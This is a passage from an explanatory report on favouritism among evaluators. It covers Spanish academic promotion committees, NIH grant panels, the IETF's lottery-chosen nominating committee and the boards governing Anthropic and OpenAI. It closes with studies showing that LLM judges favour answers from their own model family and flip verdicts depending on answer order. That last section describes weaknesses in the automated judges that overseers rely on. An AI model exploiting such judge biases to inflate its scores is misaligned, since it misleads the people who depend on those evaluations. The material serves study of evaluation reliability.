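|---|---|---|
| Thesis adviser or co-author | +8.8 points | −0.09 |
| Someone from the same university | +4.0 points | −0.09 |
| Weak tie, such as an examiner of the candidate's thesis | +2.1 points | +0.07 |

The later record covers the five years after the exam and combines publications, citations and work on doctoral committees, adjusted for age. Having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped candidates a great deal. By comparison, a candidate one standard deviation above average in all of publications, citations, doctoral students and thesis committees gained only about 7 points.

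People promoted with the help of an adviser, a co-author or a colleague went on to do somewhat weaker research than others who were promoted. Those with a weak tie did slightly better, although their overall advantage is only marginally significant. That advantage was much larger, at 0.25 standard deviations, in exams for associate professor, where candidates were younger and the committee had less of a record to judge. In the same exams, candidates helped by an adviser or co-author did worse by 0.16 standard deviations. Among new full professors, none of these ties made a clear difference to later research.

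The average drop of 0.09 understates the loss from each favour, because many candidates with an adviser on the committee would have been promoted anyway. Having an adviser or co-author there raised the chance of promotion from about 11% to 20%, so a little under half of the successful candidates with such a tie owed their promotion to it. If they account for the whole drop, their later records were about 0.2 standard deviations below those of other successful candidates. That loss is real but moderate, since successful candidates were on average 0.46 standard deviations above the typical applicant.

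An adviser may have good reasons beyond research to support a candidate, such as knowing that the candidate teaches well or helps colleagues. Zinovyeva and Bagues doubt that this could explain such a large advantage, partly because eligible evaluators said in a survey that publications mattered most. In the published version (2015), they again concluded that bias outweighed any gain in information when the evaluator was an adviser, colleague or co-author.

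### Telling a favour from knowledge

Another problem with judging candidates by their later work is that promotion itself might affect connected and unconnected people differently. For instance, a new professor whose adviser runs the department might have more administrative work and publish less for that reason. To avoid this problem, Bramoullé and Huremović (2017), in *Promotion through Connections*, used only what was known on the day of the exam.

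They start from the fact that favours and information leave different traces. In their basic model, the probability of promotion is

Φ[(record + favour − threshold) / spread],

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The spread reflects what the committee knows about candidates that researchers can't see in the data. A favour works like a lower threshold and helps everyone who receives it. Extra information can be good or bad news, so it increases the spread and makes the visible record matter less.

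Suppose the threshold is 1 and the normal spread is 1. One candidate has a record of 0 and another has a record of 2.

| Tie to the committee | Weaker record | Stronger record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 84% |
| A favour worth 0.5 | 31% | 93% |
| Information that raises the spread to 1.5 | 25% | 75% |

A favour raises both candidates' chances, while information raises the weaker candidate's chances but lowers the stronger one's, because someone who already looks excellent has more to lose from bad news than to gain from good news. Bramoullé and Huremović could estimate both effects by comparing how connected and unconnected candidates fared at each level of record.

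A study of Spanish promotion exams found that, for associate professor, weak ties gave evaluators information about candidates and led to no detectable favours. Strong ties brought both, with favours the larger effect. In exams for full professor, where candidates had long public records, the study found no information effect and strong favours from both kinds of tie. This mostly agrees with what Zinovyeva and Bagues found from candidates' later research, which is reassuring because the two methods rely on different assumptions. However, favours could pass for information in the newer method if evaluators gave the biggest ones to connected candidates with the weakest records, because that would also make the record seem less important.

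### What the draw did and did not fix

Spain's lottery kept universities from picking friendly committees, but committee members still helped their friends, so it mostly changed which candidates benefited. Professors were supposed to withdraw if they had a very close personal connection with a candidate, but of the 832 who were assigned to evaluate their own former doctoral students, only 22 stepped down.

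The lottery also favoured large departments, because they had more members in the draw. Candidates from larger departments could expect 0.65 colleagues on the committee, and those from smaller ones 0.08. Each colleague added 6.9 points for a candidate from a small department and 3.6 for one from a large department. Multiplying these figures gives candidates from large departments an average boost of about 2.3 points, and those from small departments less than 0.6.

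Zinovyeva and Bagues recommend adding strict conflict-of-interest rules while keeping outside evaluators who know the candidate slightly. This would be difficult in small disciplines, where nearly everyone eligible to judge has worked with an applicant, so they suggest defining disciplines broadly enough to leave enough evaluators.

The timing of the draw also affects who applies. Italy drew its committees at random too, and *Connections in Scientific Committees and Applicants' Self-Selection* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2019) found that researchers there with a connection on the committee were less likely to apply but more likely to succeed if they did. A friendly evaluator may have warned weaker candidates to wait. Ignoring this self-selection would overstate the advantage of a connection by 29%. Spain's figures don't have this bias because it closed its list of applicants before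 drawing the committee.

Another approach is to change the mix of evaluators, in the hope that they will favour candidates like themselves. *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2015) tested this for women, using 100,000 applications in Italy and Spain and 8,000 randomly selected evaluators. Having more women on a committee increased neither the number nor the quality of the women who qualified. Individual voting reports suggest that men became less favourable to female candidates once a woman joined the committee. Shared gender was a poor guide to how an evaluator would vote, although favouritism between advisers and their students was strong in these exams.

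### Biased experts on medical grants

Research on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research on the advice of panels of scientists, suggests that excluding connected evaluators to reduce bias can backfire.

Danielle Li compared applicants whose work had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones, so if reviewers favour work close to their own, applicants cited by more permanent members should do better. An appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* shows that applicants with the same number of citing reviewers had a similar range of quality whether those reviewers were permanent or temporary. This makes the comparison fairly credible, although it doesn't rely on a lottery like Spain's.

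Li (2017) reports in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* that reviewers were both more biased and better informed about projects in their own area. Overall, the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, so seeking out impartial reviewers could lower the quality of funded research. In a working paper, Li (2013) wrote that the benefits "tend to dominate", but the published wording leaves room for the two effects to be about equal.

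A biased reviewer can choose better than an impartial one if he knows more about the subject. Suppose two applications compete, and each is equally likely to be the better one. A reviewer from another field picks the better application 60% of the time. A reviewer who works on the same problem as one of the applicants can tell which is better 80% of the time, but half the times he judges the other application to be better, he backs the familiar one anyway. He still chooses the better application 65% of the time. His accuracy would fall to 60% only if he overrode his own judgement in two-thirds of those cases.

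The familiar application also wins 75% of these contests, although it deserves to win only half. A funder that cares about the quality of this year's grants should prefer the biased expert, but an applicant working on the unfamiliar problem would not.

Over time, that unfairness could also reduce quality. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li asks whether a researcher who expects bias against her field or institution would put as much effort into her work. Li told the American Economic Association that some students might decide not to enter a field that looks like an old boys' club. Her comparison of grant applications can't measure these losses, because it doesn't include people who never applied.

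The NIH and Spanish findings are more consistent than they first appear. An NIH reviewer who has cited an applicant knows the applicant's work but may never have met them. That reviewer is more like a Spanish examiner with a weak tie to a candidate than like the candidate's thesis adviser, and in the exams for associate professor, examiners with weak ties knew more about candidates without detectably favouring them. Replacing every familiar evaluator with a stranger, for example by using another company's model as a judge, risks losing that knowledge along with the bias. Excluding only evaluators with the closest ties would probably preserve more of it.

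### A nominating committee chosen by lottery

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, uses a lottery to pick the people who choose its leaders.

Under the IETF's rules, a nominating committee with ten voting members selects people for several leadership bodies, including the steering group that approves standards. Sitting members of those bodies can't volunteer for the committee, so they have no vote on who replaces them.

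A non-voting chair publishes a list of qualified volunteers and announces which future numbers will decide the draw, such as the results of public lotteries on a given date. Once those numbers are out, a fixed formula uses them to order the list. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2023) describes a method of this kind, which lets anyone repeat the calculation and confirm that the chair didn't cheat. The chair takes the first ten names, skipping anyone whose main affiliation already has two members on the committee, and the community then has time to challenge the result.

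The committee collects nominations and comments, then chooses a candidate for each open seat. A separate body has to confirm the choices. For the steering group, that body is the Internet Architecture Board, whose own members were chosen by earlier nominating committees. Existing leaders can therefore still veto candidates for one another's groups. They can also nominate candidates, like anyone else in the community, but a confirming body that rejects the committee's choice can't substitute its own.

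Using numbers that are not yet known prevents the chair from trying several draws and keeping the best one. The list of names must also be fixed beforehand, because adding a single name afterwards can change who wins. BTW Media's *The NomCom lottery and the insider pool* notes an earlier warning that even an innocent change to the published list could make the draw impossible to verify.

The limit of two members per affiliation protects against a company that fills the pool with its own volunteers. Without it, an employer that supplied 30% of the volunteers would have roughly a 5% chance of getting six or more of the ten seats, and one that supplied half would have about a 38% chance. With the limit, at least three organisations would have to work together to get six votes. But the rule depends on what people declare as their main affiliation, and a consultant's clients may not appear there.

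Who can enter the pool matters as much as how the chair draws from it. Volunteers once had to have attended three of the last five meetings in person, which was expensive but made involvement hard to fake. The IETF then held six consecutive meetings online in 2020 and 2021. *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) sets out the revised rules, which count online attendance and also admit some people who have recently chaired working groups or written standards. This opens the lottery to people who can't afford to travel, but it also makes a sudden surge of volunteers cheaper to organise. Duke discusses that risk at length and calculates how likely an organisation would be to capture the committee.

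Even an honest draw reflects the makeup of its pool. BTW Media praises the procedure's openness but objects that it selects from insiders. Small groups may also get no seats by chance. With ten seats, a group that makes up a tenth of the volunteers has about a 35% chance of getting none, and the next year's committee may look quite different. This turnover makes it hard for any faction to keep control of the committee, but it also leaves much of the committee new to the job each year.

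The IETF's design can't show whether the lottery produces better leaders. Every committee is drawn by lot, so there is no concurrent comparison group like the factories in Gujarat that kept hiring their own auditors. The procedure lets people check that nobody picked the ten voters. But how well those ten choose depends on what they know about the candidates, and the draw doesn't select for that knowledge beyond the basic requirements for volunteering.

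## The boards and trusts that govern AI companies

At the IETF, a committee drawn by lot chooses the leaders, so they can't vote on their own replacements. Anthropic also has a separate body choose most of its directors. This body is a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, but they choose their own successors. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit board controlled the company and filled its own seats. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, then agreed within five days to take him back.

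Anthropic wanted an unusual structure because the public can't hold a company's directors to account. Shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and customers can bargain over terms, but a person harmed by somebody else's use of an AI system can do neither. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. That legal form lets directors weigh the public's interests against profit, but it doesn't make them answer to anyone on the public's behalf.

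### How the trust works

The trust owns one special Class T share, which earns nothing but lets it elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes the original plan. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised money. The board now has seven seats, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of them.

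Trustees advise the company and choose directors, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They also get advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). If they object to such a step, they have to stop it through the directors they elected.

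Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the sitting trustees have elected new ones, so the trust is in effect a self-perpetuating board. Trustees have to consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but they don't need the company's consent.

Each trustee serves a one-year term, which Morley and colleagues present as a way to make trustees regularly reassess one another. But trustees can renew one another's terms any number of times, so the check works only if they are willing to vote out a colleague who also votes on them. If they renew terms routinely, trustees won't expect to leave, and the short terms won't discourage entrenchment.

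Anthropic's trust has a stated purpose, to help humanity as a whole, instead of named beneficiaries, which affects who can go to court. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trust's lawyers name nobody who could sue on humanity's behalf. At Hershey, former pupils couldn't sue over a trust meant to help children like them.

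### Every change of trustee

| Date | Change | Background or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson | Policy research, global development, global health, AI alignment, effective altruism |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | Possible conflicts with policy work at the RAND Corporation, which he runs |
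| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | A post at the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | National security |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins | Law and public policy; former California Supreme Court justice |
| Mid-2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | Economics; former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | A job as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer |
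| By October 2026 | Bahl and Robinson have left | |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | Astrophysics; advises the US government on national security |

From April 2024 to June 2025, only three of the five trustee seats were filled. By October 2026, Shah was the only founding trustee left, and one seat was still empty.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar went straight from the trust to a senior job at Anthropic. This is awkward because trustees are supposed to be independent and own no stake in the company. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced anything he did as a trustee. Still, trustees who know such jobs are possible have a reason to stay on good terms with the managers whose board they elect. A waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company would reduce that incentive.

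### Drift, adaptation or neither

Christiano was the only founding trustee who mainly researched AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Robinson led an organisation in the effective altruism movement, which has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, an economist and an astrophysicist, none of whom had made a career in AI safety.

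The argument for drift is that nobody seems to have decided that the trust should have no AI safety specialist. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, still described trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, the same list as in 2023. Every new trustee had an obvious qualification, but after several such choices the trust had no specialist in AI safety. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI companies closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

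The reasons announced for each appointment support the view that the trust has adapted, but only weakly, because an announcement would include a good reason for almost any appointment. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic cited AI's growing effect on national security. Shah said of Cuéllar's appointment that AI was becoming central to competition between countries. The company had also changed, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026. A former central banker knows about large-scale economic disruption, which Anthropic had listed in 2023 among the dangers of AI.

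There may also be no pattern to explain. There have been only four appointments, and Matheny and Christiano both left because of other work. Many AI safety researchers work for AI companies or own shares in one, so a trust that insists on financial independence has fewer of them to choose from. Anthropic's board also chose the first five trustees, while the trustees chose the rest, so the contrast between the two groups might reflect different preferences between the company and the trustees, with neither changing over time.

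The directors the trust has elected are better evidence of its aims than the trustees' careers are. Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, joined the board in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in May 2025. Both appointments came before any new trustee arrived. Chris Liddell, a former White House official and corporate finance chief, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in 2026. All four are senior managers, and none is an AI safety researcher.

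So the trust was choosing much the same sort of director before and after its own membership changed. This is evidence against drift since 2024, but it doesn't answer critics who think the trust should have been choosing safety specialists all along. Experienced executives may well be better than safety specialists at supervising a chief executive. The trustees' expertise has clearly shifted, but the case that their aims have shifted is weak. Testing it would take a decision in which safety would cost the company a lot of money.

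### Votes after the share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The offering and a private sale together totaled nearly $120 billion. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust now elects four of the seven directors, though one of its choices needs further approval. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote.

In that general vote, a single Class F share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes. The ordinary Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%, so the founders would win even if every other shareholder voted against them. Before the offering, according to loops, investors in one class of shares had their own director. The general vote replaced that arrangement, so Anthropic removed the only seat that outside investors could fill by themselves while taking on many more outside investors.

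The founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to vote. Otherwise, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

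Public shareholders would then decide the general vote, but they couldn't use it to change the board quickly. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. A shareholder who wanted to replace all three directors outside the trust's control might have to win several elections in a row.

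Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, but their shares have no general vote. They and other suppliers have contracts that govern when Anthropic gets financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

The founders also have some influence over board nominations. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The exemption matters because directors of listed companies have tended to be less independent when the chief executive helped to choose them.

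The same committee is notified before the trustees appoint a new trustee. This gives the company time to object, which matters more if an objection can have consequences. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's staff are an outside check on the trustees, but they work for the chief executive, so they aren't independent of the people the trust is supposed to supervise.

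The trustees have also weakened their own position by leaving a board seat empty. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. For at least four months, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, although the trust had the legal right to a majority. As loops reads the company's charter at the time, the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

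Supporters of founder control can point to share returns. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after going public, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on keeping control, so founder control may be a result of a company's strength rather than its cause. Anthropic also did not set up the trust to protect shareholder returns.

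### Who could end the trust

Neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public when loops reviewed Anthropic's structure in October 2026. The voting agreement might oblige the trustees to elect particular directors, and the trust agreement might contain extra rules about who can become a trustee. Outsiders therefore know that the trust can elect four directors, but not how freely it can choose them.

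In the version that Morley and colleagues describe, the trust could be changed substantially in three ways. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the directors. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, but neither Anthropic nor the lawyers gave the percentages.

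The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had partly answered this in 2023, when it described the trust as an experiment and said that designers rarely get such a thing right the first time, so somebody needs to be able to fix it without the trustees' permission. That is a sensible argument for having an override, but it does little to justify keeping the threshold for using it secret, since investors and the public can't judge whether the override is a remedy for disaster or an ordinary veto.

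The threshold matters a great deal now that the founders have 50.1% of the general vote. If it is 75% of those votes, nobody could reach it without the founders, because everybody else has only 49.9%. The founders would need another 24.9 points, or about half of the Class A votes, some of which they also own. They would then be both the trust's main protectors and the people best placed to abolish it. If the founders' special share doesn't count towards the supermajority, ordinary shareholders would decide.

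The company's charter made the trust look safer. Loops found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust, and even a vote to turn the Class T share into an ordinary share needed the trust's consent. But this was the charter before the offering, and the trust agreement could still contain a way to dissolve the trust from within.

Readers of the 2024 post also disagreed about what Google's and Amazon's investments implied about the trust's power. One commenter, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, assumed that the two companies must have more power than the trust, because otherwise they wouldn't have invested. Another replied that people often invest despite a real chance of losing everything if they expect a high enough return. The second view seems stronger, because an investor who thinks the trust is unlikely to do anything drastic can accept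 its power even with no way to stop it.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a company that it controlled, so that it could raise money from investors. The nonprofit's directors elected their own colleagues and successors, and the company's investors had no vote in those elections.

The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left that year. The New York Times reported that the remaining six couldn't agree on any of four candidates for one of the vacant seats. On 17 November Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, four of the six directors, dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. Four votes would not have been a majority on a board of nine, so the deadlock over new members had made the dismissal possible.

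Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them. Sutskever, a board member, signed the employees' letter calling on the board to resign. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and they also had money at stake, because they had expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion.

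Nobody outside the board had the legal power to replace a director. The outgoing directors formally appointed their successors, as they always had, but this time they had to negotiate the names with Altman's side. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board and accepted an investigation. In March 2024 the three directors added four more, including Altman.

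The investigation, by the law firm WilmerHale, found that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That finding conflicts with reports that safety was part of the reason. The new directors commissioned the investigation and published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached their conclusion.

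Coles and colleagues measured co-option in listed companies as the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. Of OpenAI's six directors in November 2023, only Toner had joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019, a co-option of 0.17. By March 2024 five of seven had, which raised it to 0.71, well above the average in the listed companies. The new directors may be willing to dismiss Altman, but they joined just after seeing most of the directors who tried to do so lose their seats.

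Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, has criticised this kind of structure for the opposite reason. Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and left its social mission to an independent board. After that board decided to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory, several US states sold pension holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. Fried told Fortune that such directors could do any amount of damage to Unilever and "couldn't easily be removed". He called the arrangement ill-considered, and until OpenAI adopted a similar one he had assumed that nobody would copy it.

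OpenAI's directors were just as hard to remove legally, yet most of them were gone within days. An ice cream brand can carry on if some staff leave in protest, but most of OpenAI's value would have gone to Microsoft with its researchers. Legal independence protects a board less when the people it oversees can leave and take most of the organisation's value with them.

### What the attorneys general required

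In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had authority over the nonprofit because it is incorporated in Delaware and based in California. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. When the restructuring went ahead in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of a new public benefit corporation and the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors.

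The attorneys general agreed not to object, subject to conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' interests. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and can attend the company's board meetings, but he is not a member of the company's board. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

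At first, Kolter was the only Foundation director who wasn't also a director of the company, so the Foundation's board was supervising a board made up almost entirely of its own members. One condition gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who weren't on the company's board. Two such directors can raise concerns and ask for explanations, but they can't outvote the directors who serve on both boards.

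The attorneys general placed conditions on the Foundation's self-perpetuating board but gave nobody else a vote on its directors, as public officials did with the Hershey school. The attorneys general had an unusually good opportunity to ask for more, because OpenAI needed them not to block a restructuring that its investors wanted. They had less leverage once the restructuring was complete.

Public exposure also led Summers to resign from OpenAI's board in November 2025, after a congressional committee published his correspondence with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Neither the committee nor the press had any formal say over the board, and the remaining directors were free to decide whether to replace him and with whom.

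### Which outsiders can change the members

| Group | Anthropic in late 2026 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Elect three of seven directors if most of them agree | No special vote; Altman negotiated over the new board in 2023 |
| Employees | Vote on limited matters | No vote; their threat to leave forced most of the board out in 2023 |
| Investors | Can't outvote the founders for three seats; no vote for the other four | No vote for the Foundation's board or the company's |
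| Attorneys general | No charity like OpenAI's to supervise | Required some separation between the two boards in 2025 |

The two columns rest on different kinds of evidence. A crisis at OpenAI showed who could influence its board, while most of what people know about Anthropic's trust comes from documents. If directors elected by the trust ever dismissed Anthropic's chief executive, employees there could threaten to leave too, and companies with computing power to offer would probably want to hire them.

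The trust might survive such a confrontation better than OpenAI's old board did. Its trustees would not make the disputed decision themselves, so even if employees forced out the directors, the trust would still have the right to choose four new ones. But the founders would keep the power to elect three directors, and some combination of founders, employees and shareholders might be able to change the trust itself. Publishing the trust agreement would at least show which combination could do so.

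## AI models as judges of related models

The directors who oversee an AI company's models rely on test results, which often come from judge models. A judge may come from the same developer's line of models, or family, as the model it is judging. *Same-family preference* is a judge's tendency to favor models from its own family over equally good models from other families. It is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own family's answers may be biased or may be right.

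### From a verdict to a ranking

In a pairwise comparison, the judge model receives a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained small models from three families to comment on people's stories. Larger models from the same three families then compared these comments with those of other systems. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and its preference counted only if it was the same both times. The majority of the three judges decided the winner.

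To turn many such verdicts into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each candidate an ability score a and sets the chance that candidate i beats candidate j at

1 / (1 + e^−(aᵢ − aⱼ)).

The scores that best fit the verdicts give the ranking. A lead of 0.37, for example, corresponds to winning about 59% of the time.

Developers can use the same verdicts to choose training data, either by keeping the winning answers or by training a model to prefer them to the losing ones.

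### Four families judge one another

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. They used 194 prompts from public test collections. A judge from each family compared the answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, but no judge scored its own text. This produced 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges).

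A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The Qwen judge gave Qwen an average score of 0.620 over all its comparisons. A simple test for bias is to compare this with the judge's average score for the other three families. Each comparison splits one point between two families, so a judge's four average scores always add up to 2, and the other three families averaged (2 − 0.620) / 3 = 0.460. The difference is +0.160, which makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased. The same calculation for Yi gives 0.497 − 0.501 = −0.004, which makes its judge look fair.

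But Qwen's answers were also the best of the four by the panel's verdicts. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the candidate fixed and changed the judge. Qwen scored 0.620 with its own family's judge and an average of 0.544 with the other three. Yi scored 0.497 with its own family's judge and 0.421 with the others. Yi's judge had looked fair and Qwen's had looked biased, but both raised their relative's score by 0.076.

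| Family | Score from its own family's judge | Average from the other judges | Lift, same candidate | Apparent bias, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

The apparent bias is the sum of a quality term and the lift. For Qwen, the quality term adds 0.084 to a lift of 0.076. For Yi, the quality term is -0.080, which almost cancels the lift. Anyone who judged a human board by how often its members chose people like themselves could also fail to account for the candidates' quality.

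The average lift was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4, and all four lifts were statistically significant. When Awuni and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with smaller judges running at higher numerical precision, they found a lift of 6.6 points. The overall effect was positive in all 72 combinations of judge size, prompt source and treatment of ties that they tried, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

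Llama's lift of 3.4 points may overstate its judge's bias, because one judge's favouritism can make another judge look biased. If only Gemma's judge were biased, and it gave Gemma nine extra points by taking three from each rival, Qwen would get 50 from its own fair judge and an average of 49 from the others, an apparent lift of one point. If all four judges take their relatives' extra points equally from the other three families, about two of Llama's 3.4 points come from the other judges' favouritism. The other three families would still get six or seven extra points from their own judges.

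A lift of this size changes the winner only when the candidates are close, as they often are. In a snapshot of the top ten models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard, eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models were smaller than 6.7 points. The figures are only roughly comparable because the leaderboard measures win rates differently. More directly, Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge on a panel came from the same model family as a candidate, the panel reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

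### Human labels and familiar text

Holding the candidate fixed controls for differences in the families' average quality. But Qwen's judge might still be better than the others at spotting which of Qwen's answers are good. To check this, Awuni and colleagues had three annotators with graduate training in the field label 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. The team excluded one annotator under criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs.

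The judges' preference for related models did not shrink when the analysis took account of the human verdicts. It should have shrunk if quality explained it. On the pairs that could be matched, the same-family effect was 0.370 in log-odds without the human labels and 0.382 with them. Either figure means that sharing a family with the judge multiplied a candidate's odds of winning by nearly 1.5. This is good evidence against the simplest quality explanation, but the human verdicts came from two people who often disagreed, so they can't rule out small differences in quality.

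The preference was closely related to how predictable a text was to the judge. The geometric mean of the probabilities a judge assigned to each token was about 50% for a relative's text and about 25% for text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their analysis, the same-family effect fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

The evidence does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Models in the same family might share ideas about what makes a good answer, which could make their answers both more predictable and more attractive to a related judge. The measure also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. A stronger test would vary how predictable the answers are without changing their quality.

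GRPO compares only answers from the model being trained, so a fixed bonus for the judge's own family would cancel out. A bonus for predictable wording, which can differ between those answers, would not. A judge could therefore push a successor towards predictable wording even if it showed no bias between answers from the same model on a test that didn't vary how predictable they were.

### The order of the answers

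Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen's judge, 47.3% for Llama's, 53.4% for Yi's and 78.8% for Gemma's.

Some inconsistency is expected when answers are similar. If a judge has a favourite in each pair and picks it with probability p each time, independently of the order, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Gemma's judge conflicted with itself far more often than that. A judge that ignored the content and chose the first answer 88% of the time would produce almost exactly Gemma's figure, since 0.88² + 0.12² is about 0.79.

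Averaging the verdicts from the two orders produces a tie whenever they conflict. This prevents the order from helping either candidate, but it also erases any same-family preference on those pairs. On pairs where the judge chose the same answer in both orders, the same-family lift was 21.1 points. That isn't a better estimate of the true effect, because many more of those pairs came from the Qwen judge than from the Gemma judge, and Qwen's relatives also wrote the best answers.

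### Newer and closed models

All four families date from 2024 and are well behind today's leading models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, neither of which can be downloaded. Eight models from four families answered 620 medical questions that US doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one.

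Unlike the judges in the older experiment, these models also ranked their own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Counting how often a model ranked its own answers above its competitors' would again have been a misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also tended to rank them first. It placed them 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, which was a fairly ordinary lift. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of competitors, but that was still higher than where the other judges placed them.

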